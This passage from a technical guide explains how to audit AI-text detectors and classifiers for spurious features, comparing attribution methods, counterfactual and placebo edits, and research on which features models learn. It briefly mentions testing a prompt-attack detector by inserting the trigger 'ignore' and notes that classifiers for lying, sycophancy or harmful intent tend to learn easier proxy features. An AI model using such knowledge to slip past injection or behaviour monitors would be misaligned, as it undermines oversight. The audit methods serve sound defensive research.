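Attribution explains one prediction at a time, but an auditor wants to know which tokens matter across a corpus. Auditors therefore usually compute attribution scores for many texts and average them for each token, leaving out tokens that occur only a few times.

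In the 2,000 invented peer reviews from before, "thorough" appears in 400 reviews and the double colon in 30. Suppose that nine reviews contain both. Under the toy detector, "thorough" has a Shapley value of 1 in 391 reviews and 0.5 in nine, an average of 0.99, while the double colon averages 1.85 over its 30 reviews. The double colon ranks first by average Shapley value, as it did by PMI, but "thorough" ranks first by total, 395.5 to 55.5, as it did by chi-square.

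Averaging a word's signed scores across texts can completely hide its influence. If "limitations" raises the classifier's score by 1 in short reviews and lowers it by 1 in equally many long ones, its average is zero. Averaging absolute values reveals the influence but loses its direction. It also makes noise look like importance, because LIME's random errors no longer cancel. Neither average shows when a word matters only next to another word. Plotting a histogram of each suspect word's scores and reading the texts at both ends will reveal many of these problems.

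Features that don't belong to any single token are even harder to find with attribution. If a detector relies on the length of a review, the credit may be spread over hundreds of ordinary words, so that none stands out in the list.

### Comparing the lists from two datasets

Legitimate and spurious features can both have a high average attribution. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) try to separate the two by running the same classifier on two datasets. When a film-review classifier is run on restaurant reviews, "good" should still matter to its predictions, but "Spielberg" should not.

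They score tokens by attention, the weight that the language model BERT gives each token when it combines the tokens into the summary it classifies. (Using integrated gradients instead gave similar results.) They average each token's scores and subtract λ/log(1 + c), where c is the token's count, to lower the scores of rare tokens. The choice of λ matters more than they suggest, since raising it from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the top 50 tokens. They then rescale both lists to run from 0 to 1, subtract one from the other, and treat the tokens with the largest differences as suspected spurious features.

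The subtraction only works if the artefact is missing from one of the datasets or matters much less there. If two collections of AI reviews came from the same prompt template, the double colon would rank high in both and drop out of the comparison. Legitimate words can also look suspicious because they belong to one domain. Wang and colleagues mention "ambitious" for films and "delicious" for restaurants. They therefore replace each suspect word with synonyms as a third step, and no longer treat it as suspect if the classifier's accuracy barely changes.

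Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 tokens determined the sentiment of sample sentences. A token counted as a shortcut if it did not.

| Dataset | Attention alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, the comparison added almost nothing, and most of the gain came from the synonyms. The kitchen list was mostly product words and brands, such as "utensils" and "Cuisinart". The crowd workers judged what the words mean, so these percentages don't show how strongly the classifier relied on those words.

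A second dataset for the same task can also be expensive to collect. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, instead compare a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space before and after training. They filtered Amazon reviews so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. Training on these reviews changed the nearest neighbours of "movie" from words like "film" and "music" to words like "disappointing" and "flawed". But to turn this change into a score, they use a reference classifier trained on data without the artefact, which an auditor may not have.

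### Whether the top-scoring words are the right ones

Testing an attribution method requires knowing what the classifier relies on, which nobody knows for most trained models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore planted the shortcut themselves. They added 20% more examples to three datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and in the added examples artificial tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined it. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decided the label. Models trained on the expanded datasets scored nearly 100% on test texts where only the planted tokens indicated the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The models trained on the expanded datasets must therefore have used the planted tokens on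 those texts.

They then measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. The table gives the range for BERT across the three datasets.

| Method | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
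| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The gradient's length did best, even though some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. The ranking changed for an LSTM, an older type of network. Integrated gradients found a single planted token almost every time, while the gradient's length found only about half of the planted tokens when there were two. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that a method recommended for one model will work well on another.

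These results are no longer a good guide to which method to use, because BERT and LSTMs are old models and each figure comes from a single training run. The procedure is still useful, because an auditor can plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, retrain the detector and see which method finds it. However, a planted token that determines the label is easier to find than a real artefact, which may change the score only slightly and overlap with many others.

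Schoenegger and colleagues ran the closest test to an audit of AI-text detectors. They explained the verdicts of three detectors on 305 short answers written by people or ChatGPT. Two were versions of RoBERTa, with accuracies of 99% and 92%, and the third was a cut-down DetectGPT with 74%. The comparison covered SHAP, LIME and Anchors. An Anchor is a set of tokens A for which

P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A) ≥ τ

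where f is now the predicted label and z a randomly altered copy of the text. If the toy detector calls a review AI-written at a score of 1.5 or more, the double colon alone is an Anchor, because its presence guarantees the verdict. "Thorough" doesn't need to appear in the rule at all. Schoenegger and colleagues set τ at 0.75, since stricter searches often failed to finish within an hour.

One test used hybrid documents made by shuffling together sentences from human and machine texts. If the detector classified a hybrid as machine-written, the token that the explanation method scored highest should come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP passed 69.2% of the time, Anchors 58.9%, random scores 56.5% and LIME 54.6%. SHAP's lead over random scores was much larger on the most accurate detector (81.2% against 63.5%) than on DetectGPT (63.5% against 57.7%).

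In another test, researchers took texts that the detector had classified correctly and masked the ten tokens that each method scored highest. Accuracy fell by 50.4 percentage points with SHAP, 46.9 with LIME and 28.3 with Anchors, but masking ten random tokens lowered it by 51.2 points. In texts of 50 to 150 words, masking any ten tokens probably disrupts the text enough to change the classification. LIME and SHAP also compute their scores from masked texts, so those scores may reflect the detector's reaction to the gaps as well as to the missing words. Counterfactual edits avoid much of this problem because they keep the text natural.

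Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that the TreeSHAP contributions in their 2026 system add up to the detector's log-odds almost exactly. Two language models also rated 98.6% and 94.5% of the system's written explanations faithful to those contributions. Neither result shows whether changing a feature would change the verdict, so both are weaker evidence of reliance than a direct test of that.

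### Stability, and what people learn from the scores

If two explanations of the same verdict disagree, at least one is a poor guide to the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues ran each explanation method five times on each text and measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. LIME scored 0.14 and Anchors 0.16. SHAP scored 0.70 on average, with perfect agreement for the two RoBERTa detectors. When they reworded a small part of each text without changing the verdict, SHAP scored 0.60, LIME 0.39 and Anchors 0.21.

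In another test, a language model rewrote the end of each text until the classifier's verdict flipped. An attribution method should then give the new ending more credit for the new verdict than the unchanged beginning. SHAP did so in 77% of cases, LIME in 59% and Anchors in 29%, compared with 50% for random scores.

Better scores did not clearly help people understand the detectors. In a study with 36 computer science students, participants predicted a detector's verdicts, looked at explanations for other texts and then predicted again.

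| Method | Correct before | Correct after | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |

Only the drop for LIME was statistically significant, and participants also rated LIME the most useful method. This may be partly because LIME showed ten words, while SHAP showed a score for every word. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing such explanations to untrained users but recommend SHAP for inspecting models and datasets. Their detectors date from 2019 and 2023, so the figures are little evidence of how well SHAP works on current commercial detectors.

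In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps can reveal a shortcut in an image classifier when the user doesn't already suspect it. They trained some classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three. The maps could reveal a visible mark if the researchers already knew to look for it. But when they only had images without the mark, the maps for the two kinds of classifier were too similar to tell which one was defective. The maps also sometimes highlighted a mark that the classifier ignored.

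About 200 people then judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Those who had not been told about possible shortcuts failed to find them with any of the explanation methods. Even among those who had been warned, only one method was effective, and it tests for a concept that the user names in advance. The only attribution method in this part of the study was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

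Artefacts may be somewhat easier to spot in text than in images. A ranked list of tokens from the whole training corpus will cover texts that contain the artefact, and a leftover chat prefix is easier to recognise in a list than a faint blur is in a heat map. Readers will still miss line breaks if the display leaves them out.

### Different detectors with the same scores

Detectors that behave differently can have the same scores, even when the scores are computed perfectly. In the table below, the toy detector (A) and two others (B and C) all have Shapley values of 0.5 for "thorough" and 1.5 for the double colon.

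| Detector | Neither | "Thorough" alone | Double colon alone | Both | Drop when "thorough" is deleted from a review with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose an auditor uses such a score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each for the worst case among the possible models. Then

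specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the auditor has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

When the baseline is far from the text, an attribution score that satisfies completeness can misrepresent how a detector responds to small changes in the text. Consider a detector that looks only at the number of em dashes, where f(n) is its score for a text with n dashes. If the text has five dashes and the baseline has none, completeness requires the attribution score to equal f(5) − f(0). A detector that gives 2 to any text with four to six dashes and 0 to a text with none has an attribution score of 2, although adding or removing one dash changes nothing. Another detector might give 1, 2 and 3 to texts with four, five and six dashes, and 2 to a text with none. Its attribution score is 0, although each added dash between four and six raises the detector's score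 by 1.

The theorem requires three assumptions. The feature must take more than a few values, the baseline must include values outside the range the auditor cares about, and the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the text with linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The presence of a word has only two values, so it doesn't meet the first. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to length or punctuation rates than to the word "thorough", though the table shows a similar ambiguity for words.

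A worst-case theorem also does not show whether training ever produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular, three of images and none of text, and tested whether attribution methods could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

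They recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature many times and observing the output. This can take a lot of computation. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten continuous features. Testing for the presence of one word takes two runs per text, one with the word and one without. If the auditor includes some reviews that lack the double colon, those runs are enough to distinguish A, B and C.

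## Counterfactual edits: changing the feature and watching the prediction

A counterfactual edit adds or removes one feature of a text without changing the correct label. If the detector's output changes, and the edit altered nothing else important, the detector relies on that feature. Leave-one-out and LIME also run the detector on altered texts, but they delete words mechanically to score every part of the text. In a counterfactual test, the auditor already suspects a particular feature, such as the word "thorough", and can edit it carefully.

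### The paired shift

The auditor draws a random sample of texts that contain the feature and edits each one. Before using an edited text, the auditor checks that the feature is gone and that the correct label is still the same. The detector then scores both versions. If y is the label associated with the feature, xⱼ the original text and x′ⱼ the edited one, the paired shift is

Δpⱼ = p(y | x′ⱼ) − p(y | xⱼ)

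A negative shift means that removing the feature lowered the probability of the label. Suppose an auditor replaces "thorough" in four peer reviews and gets these probabilities for "AI-written":

| Review | Original | "Thorough" replaced | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

The mean shift is −0.03. A paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error, where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n the number of pairs:

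t = mean shift / (s / √n) = −0.03 / (0.0183 / √4) = −3.29

With n − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.046, just under the usual 5% threshold. Pairing the scores makes the effect detectable. If the eight scores came from eight unrelated reviews, the differences between reviews would obscure the effect and t would be only −0.34.

The shift is statistically significant but small. If the detector flags reviews that score above 0.5, it still flags all four. The p-value is also fragile, because with only four pairs it depends on assuming that the shifts are normally distributed. An exact test that considers every combination of signs for the four shifts can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/16, or 0.125.

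With many pairs, even a trivial shift can be statistically significant. In the invented corpus, 400 reviews contain "thorough". If their shifts averaged −0.003 with the same spread, t would again be −3.29 and the p-value about 0.001, although the average change would be only 0.3 percentage points. An audit therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a p-value. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used only if removing it lowers the probability by more than 0.03 on average, with a p-value below 0.01. The four-review example fails both conditions. A large average shift is not enough either. One feature in their tests had a mean shift of −7.4 percentage points, but with only 27 pairs it was not significant. A confidence interval shows both the size of the shift and its uncertainty. For the four reviews, the 95% interval runs from −0.059 to −0.001.

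No minimum shift suits every audit, because the same shift is more likely to change the verdict on a text near the threshold. The mean shift can also be small when the edit has a serious effect on a few texts. If the edit lowers the score by 0.6 in 5% of reviews and does nothing to the others, the mean shift is again −0.03. The auditor should therefore also report how many verdicts change.

### Adding the feature to texts that lack it

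When a text contains other signs of AI writing, removal, like leave-one-out, can miss a feature that the detector uses. Adding "thorough" to a plain human review is a more sensitive test. It also shows whether choosing that word puts a reviewer at risk of being accused of using AI. For a prompt-attack detector, the same test would be to insert a trigger word such as "ignore" into a harmless prompt.

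Swapping a feature between classes can affect a detector's predictions differently in each direction. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the formatting of scientific texts and tested three public AI-text detectors on them. Giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones reversed many correct predictions for two of the detectors. Giving human texts the formatting of machine-written ones reversed at most 2% of correct predictions for any detector.

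The auditor must decide where to put the new feature. Inserting "thorough" at a random position would produce nonsense, so it is safer to find human reviews that contain "careful" and replace that word with "thorough".

### Deleting or masking the word

Deletion is the easiest edit, but it often leaves broken text. Deleting "thorough" from "a thorough evaluation" leaves "a evaluation", a mistake that a language model rarely makes. If the AI score falls, the grammatical error may be the cause rather than the missing word. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, which preserves the length but adds a symbol that real reviews never contain.

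In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much such edits reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, using versions of BERT trained on film reviews, natural language inference and reading comprehension. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Edit | Film reviews | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Replace one word using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
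| Delete about half the words | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

These losses combine the effect of odd text with the effect of losing the words themselves, so the oddness caused by a single deletion probably had little effect on these classifiers. It may have a larger effect on AI-text detectors. A zero-shot detector scores text by how predictable it is, and a deletion that leaves "a evaluation" makes the text less predictable whatever the missing word was.

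### Letting a masked language model fill the gap

A masked language model such as BERT predicts a missing word from the words around it. In a method called input marginalisation, the model proposes many replacements, and the method averages the classifier's scores over them:

average score = Σ_w q(w) f(text with w in the gap)

Here q(w) is the language model's probability for the word w, and f is the classifier's score. The text stays fluent, but the candidate replacements include the original word. Suppose the classifier gives a review 0.9 with "thorough" and 0.3 with any other word in its place, and BERT gives "thorough" a probability of 0.98. The average score is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888. The word's estimated effect is then 0.9 − 0.888 = 0.012, even though replacing it with any other word would lower the score by 0.6.

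BERT's top guess was the original word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time in the three datasets that Pham and colleagues used. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's importance score was near zero. The score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's last layer three times, so it depended little on the classifier.

Earlier research had reported that input marginalisation was better than replacing the word with a placeholder. Pham and colleagues traced this result to the evaluation, which also used BERT to replace words. When the evaluation deleted words instead, input marginalisation did worse than two kinds of placeholder and worse than plain deletion, which they added to the comparison. In four other evaluations, they found no evidence that it was better than deletion. BERT's replacements did slightly improve LIME in tests that retrained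 the classifier, perhaps because LIME removes so many words at once. The classifiers they tested are old, but the problem with predictable words follows from the formula and would affect any classifier.

This problem is likely to be particularly bad for AI-text detectors, because stock phrases are among the features an auditor most wants to test, and a language model can easily complete them.

One fix is to rule out the original word, though Pham and colleagues object that the remaining candidates may be so improbable that the text becomes unnatural again. This is a problem for "hot air balloons" but less so for "a thorough evaluation", where "careful" or "detailed" would fit. An auditor testing a single word can write a short list of replacements by hand.

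The choice of replacement also affects the result. Replacing "thorough" with "rigorous" measures the difference between the two words' effects on the prediction. If both words push the detector toward predicting AI writing by similar amounts, the shift will be close to zero and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't rely on "thorough". Trying several replacements and reporting each shift separately would expose this error.

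### Human editors

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that favourable ones became unfavourable and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. This is the opposite of a label-preserving edit, because it changes the words that determine the label and leaves the rest alone. A classifier that relies on the unchanged words should tend to repeat its original prediction even though the correct label has changed.

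A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews labelled 80% of original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. Its most heavily weighted words included "romantic" for favourable reviews and "horror" for unfavourable ones, which the workers had no reason to edit. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Such a drop in accuracy shows that a classifier relies on something in the unchanged text, but doesn't identify the feature. To test "thorough", the auditor would give editors the opposite instruction, to replace that word and keep everything that bears on the label.

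Human editing takes time and money. In a project by Kaushik and colleagues, each film review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents to revise, and the whole project, which included natural language inference, cost $10,778. Editors also disagree about the smallest change that will flip the label. When two workers revised each review, the positions that both changed made up 41.6% of the positions that either changed in the shortest reviews, and 16.2% in the longest.

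Even careful edits leave traces that a classifier under audit could respond to. BERT, trained to distinguish rewritten film reviews from the originals, reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Language models as editors

A language model can make thousands of fluent edits cheaply, but it may fail to remove the feature or may change the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore check each edit that GPT-4o makes. A short piece of code checks that the feature is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label still applies. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

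A human reviewer examined 100 edits that had passed both checks. The original label was still correct in 94, and the feature had been fully removed in 98. Most of the label errors came from subtle changes in natural language inference examples, such as softening "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. These errors can be mistaken for reliance on the feature, because a good classifier should lower the probability of contradiction when an edit weakens the contradiction. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the accepted edits, especially those with the largest shifts.

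### Natural texts that differ in one word

An auditor can avoid writing edits by looking for pairs of existing texts that are nearly the same apart from the suspect word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, take up to five words on each side of the suspect word, represent that context as a vector using BERT, and find the sentence without the word whose context is most similar. With labels of 1 and −1, they estimate the effect of a word w as

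τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where s runs over the N sentences containing w and s* is the best match for s. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a favourable sentence, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", from an unfavourable one. Replacing "refreshing" therefore appears to matter. A favourable sentence about a film "under the direction of Spielberg" matches another favourable one with "Kevin", so "Spielberg" appears not to.

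The estimate is biased when the data contain no good match. Wang and Culotta therefore feed the estimate and measures of match quality into a small classifier, which they train on 200 to 300 words that people have marked as genuine or spurious. The classifier's AUROC was between 66 and 82.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), by the same researchers, develops the idea further. For each word, the method searches only sentences with the opposite label and keeps the best match, called the closest opposite match. If the similarity of the contexts exceeds 0.95, it treats the word as a likely cause of the label. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" match with a similarity of 1.00. Most of the words it identified were genuine causes, but it missed many others. High similarity also doesn't guarantee a clean comparison. For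 example, "It was a boring read" matched "The book was great and long" at 0.998.

Both versions compare the labels of the two sentences, so they test whether a word matters to the correct label. To test for reliance, the auditor would have to run the detector on both sentences and compare the outputs, which would still be affected by every other difference between the sentences. Matching on labels also works poorly for authorship, because people and models write many nearly identical sentences. Almost any word may have a close match with the opposite label, and that match would not show that the word had anything to do with who wrote the text.

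### Edits that change more than the feature

Replacing a word can also change the length of the text, the average word length and the predictability of the next word. Removing bullet points requires new connecting words. A broader paraphrase changes even more. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, some paraphrases aimed at one internal feature changed the other active features more than they changed the target.

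Features that occur together are hard to test separately. If nearly every "thorough" in the corpus belongs to "a thorough evaluation", replacing the word also breaks up the phrase, and either change could have shifted the prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava by default remove all the suspect features in a text together. In their toxicity data, removing exclamations along with the other suspect features lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, while removing only the exclamations caused no significant shift. They treat the joint shift as an upper limit on each feature's contribution, but that limit can fail if one removed feature raises the probability and another lowers it, because the two effects partly cancel.

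When two features can vary independently, an auditor can make all four combinations. For a review with "thorough" and a double colon, these are one version with both, one with neither and two with one each. Comparing their predictions shows whether each feature affects the prediction on its own and whether its effect depends on the other. Some features can't vary independently. A text can't get much shorter without losing words, and replacing long words with short ones changes the vocabulary as well as the average word length.

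### Editing a human text can change its label

A reader can check a film review's sentiment label after an edit because sentiment depends on the words, whereas authorship depends on how the text was produced. If a language model edits a human-written review, part of the result is AI-written. A higher AI score could be a correct response to the language model's writing, even if the edit was only meant to remove "thorough".

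*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that GLTR, an older statistical detector, flagged 6.8% of purely human texts and 40.9% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" edits. When Llama-2-7B made the edits, the commercial detectors also flagged more texts, with ZeroGPT flagging 32.3%, Pangram 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7%. If a language model makes the counterfactual edits, an increase this large could hide a fall in the flag rate caused by removing the feature.

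These figures are much higher than the roughly 3% that Saha and colleagues found when they ran Pangram and GPTZero on lightly polished peer reviews. The commercial detectors may have improved in the meantime, and Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, may have changed more than its instructions allowed. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) also found that lightly edited human reviews were hard to detect. The editing model's influence may be negligible or large, so an auditor has to measure it for the particular model and detector.

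The effect grows with the amount of editing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes a test in which its new detector had to separate 936 human drafts, each edited by AI at three intensities, from texts written entirely by AI.

| Version of the human drafts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.5 |
| 20–40% edited | 88.1 |
| 40–60% edited | 82.3 |
| 60–80% edited | 77.7 |

Whether the fall counts as an error depends on whether a heavily edited draft is still human writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) avoids this choice by training a detector with a third label for human text polished by a model. Auditors can't add a label to someone else's detector, but they can avoid the question by editing human texts without a language model.

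Text edited by a human is still human-written, but the editing may shift its score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined academic writing by non-native speakers before and after human editing. For several detectors, the shift was larger when the editing was heavier. For one based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, the shift was 0.44 standard deviations over all texts and 0.71 over the heavily edited ones. That detector was useless for this kind of writing, since it flagged more than 99% of the heavily edited texts even before editing. Still, the larger shift under heavier editing is a reason to keep human edits small too.

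The risk is lower when a model edits a machine-written text, because the text remains machine-written. For human-written texts, the safest method is to write the replacement list by hand and make the swaps with a program.

### Rule-based edits and placebos

A program can make the same change in every text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used programs to alter line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes in scientific texts. They required the original and edited versions to have the same letters and digits in the same order, so no word could change. The programs took the typical line lengths and punctuation rates from the human or machine texts in the same dataset.

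They also used a placebo, an edit of the same kind that should not remove the feature. Each machine-written text got one version with human formatting and one with freshly applied machine formatting. They subtracted the average score drop under the placebo from the average drop under the real edit. The original score cancels, leaving

net drop = average of [s(machine formatting) − s(human formatting)]

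where s is the detector's score for "machine-written". Any reaction to reformatting in general also drops out, if it is the same for both versions.

They tested three older public detectors on arXiv abstracts from three benchmarks that none of the detectors had trained on. The table shows the range over the three, with the placebo subtracted from both effects.

| Detector | Machine abstracts detected before editing | Correct verdicts reversed | Drop in average score |
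|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained to detect ChatGPT | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The ChatGPT detector clearly relied on formatting. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, shows why the average score matters as well as the reversal rate. Up to 18% of its correct verdicts reversed, but its average score barely changed. The reversal rate covers only the minority of machine-written abstracts that a detector had correctly identified, and that selection can inflate the effect.

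Voznyuk and Grabovoy used IDMGSP, the corpus in which line breaks are more common in machine texts, to test whether selection explained the result. If it did, human formatting should still have reversed more verdicts than the placebo. For the ChatGPT detector, human formatting reversed 7.9% of verdicts and machine formatting reversed 41.8%. In CHEAT, a collection of abstracts where the two classes have nearly the same formatting, the net effect was close to zero. Together, these results are strong evidence that the detector responded to the formatting itself.

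The experiment covers only whitespace and punctuation. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that no edit to a feature such as average word length can meet their requirement, because changing that feature means changing words.

*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) tests another control, for features that point to machine authorship in one setting and human authorship in another. It shuffles the tokens in each text to remove meaning from the comparison, and varies either the suspected feature or a different feature of the same form. Seven detectors stayed near chance on random shuffled texts but separated the texts much better when the suspected feature varied. The comparison with other features is useful, but shuffled text is so unnatural that a detector might respond differently to the same feature in a real review.

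To build a placebo for a single word, the auditor can replace another word of the same type in the same review. That other word should be about as common as the suspect word and have no association with the label. Suppose that replacing "recent" with "new" in the four reviews gives scores of 0.87, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.58. The placebo then shifts the score by −0.025 on average. Subtracting the placebo shift leaves a mean shift of −0.005 for "thorough" (t = −0.52), so the four reviews no longer provide evidence that the detector relies on that word. If a language model or a person makes the edits, the same editor should also make the placebo edits, so that the editor's influence cancels as far as possible.

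## Do strong associations predict what the model uses?

Counting n-grams takes little effort, but testing a single feature with edits means rewriting dozens of texts and checking each one. An auditor could skip most of that work if the features at the top of an association ranking were also the ones the classifier relies on. They often are, but a classifier can also rely on low-ranked features or make no use of high-ranked ones.

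### Four cases

| | The model relies on it | The model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly associated with the label | Whitespace in the M4 abstracts, very likely, for the RoBERTa detector | The same whitespace, for the DeBERTa detector |
| Weakly associated or not at all | Length, for a detector that counts stock phrases per 100 words | A typo that is equally common in both classes |

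A classifier tends to learn to rely on a feature associated with the label if the feature is common, easy to compute from the tokens and not redundant. If any of these conditions fails, the model may not use the feature, even if the association is strong. For example, DeBERTa does not use line breaks because its tokenizer discards them.

A model can also fail to use a feature because a competing one is easier to learn. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. Half of the sequences contained both a target feature, which defined the label, and a spurious one, the number 2. The other half contained neither. They then replaced some sequences with counterexamples that contained a 2 but lacked the target feature. When the target was just as simple (the presence of the number 1),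 200 counterexamples were enough to stop the 2 from misleading the network. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making such errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

Difficulty here is the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the model's representation of each text. It was about 300 bits for "contains a 1" and about 398,000 for the matching numbers. When language models such as BERT and T5 were trained to recognise grammatical sentences, difficulty and the number of counterexamples again helped to predict which feature a model used. Pretraining on large amounts of general text therefore affects which associations a classifier later picks up.

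Reliance without association is harder to find, because counting gives the auditor no reason to look. Suppose that AI reviews contain two stock phrases per 100 words and human reviews one, and that both are equally long on average. A detector could compute

score = stock phrases − 1.5 × (words / 100)

and flag any review that scores above zero. A 300-word review with four stock phrases scores −0.5. If its author cuts 100 words of plain text, the score rises to 1 and the detector flags it. Length has no association with authorship here, yet the detector relies on it. Bold headers that point to AI at one conference and to humans at another have the same effect.

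Pretraining can also make a classifier rely on words that barely appear in its training data. A detector that learns to respond to "thorough" may also respond to "rigorous", because the underlying language model already represents the two words similarly. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training examples to reduce thousands of spurious correlations at once. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of the corresponding biases, and for 2-grams the bias got worse. An auditor therefore can't rule out reliance on a word just because its association score is low.

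### Two features that predict the label equally well

Competition between features is easiest to study when both predict the label perfectly, because every association score is then the same for both. In one series of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to tell the two classes apart. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it classified them by language.

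They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. For features A and B, let D(A, B) be the average log-odds, over the two kinds of mismatched text, by which the classifier favoured the label that A indicated. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single number s, its strength, so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

much as the ratings of two chess players predict the result of a game. When they left one pair out and estimated the strengths from the rest, they predicted the winner of that pair correctly 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, although harmfulness did better in a model with 27 billion parameters. A detector meant to recognise harmful intent may therefore learn some easier feature that happens to accompany it.

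These results are for fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole language model. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the unchanged model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for a text. Feature strengths were also consistent for probes, but the order of the features differed from fine-tuning (the rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means the same order).

A short calculation largely explains which feature a probe follows. Suppose that feature A shifts a text's average activations by a vector a in one direction or the other, and that B does the same with b. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −a − b from a common centre, so the probe scores texts along the direction a + b. A mismatched text lies at a − b and scores

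(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. This rule described fine-tuned models much less well. They relied on marks that occurred once in a passage, such as a planted word, far more than the size of the shift would suggest, and the researchers could not establish why. A leftover chat prefix in an AI-text corpus is one such mark, so an auditor who finds that a probe ignores it shouldn't assume that a fine-tuned detector does too.

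Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely on it more but barely affected probes. For some pairs of features, reversing which values went together also changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

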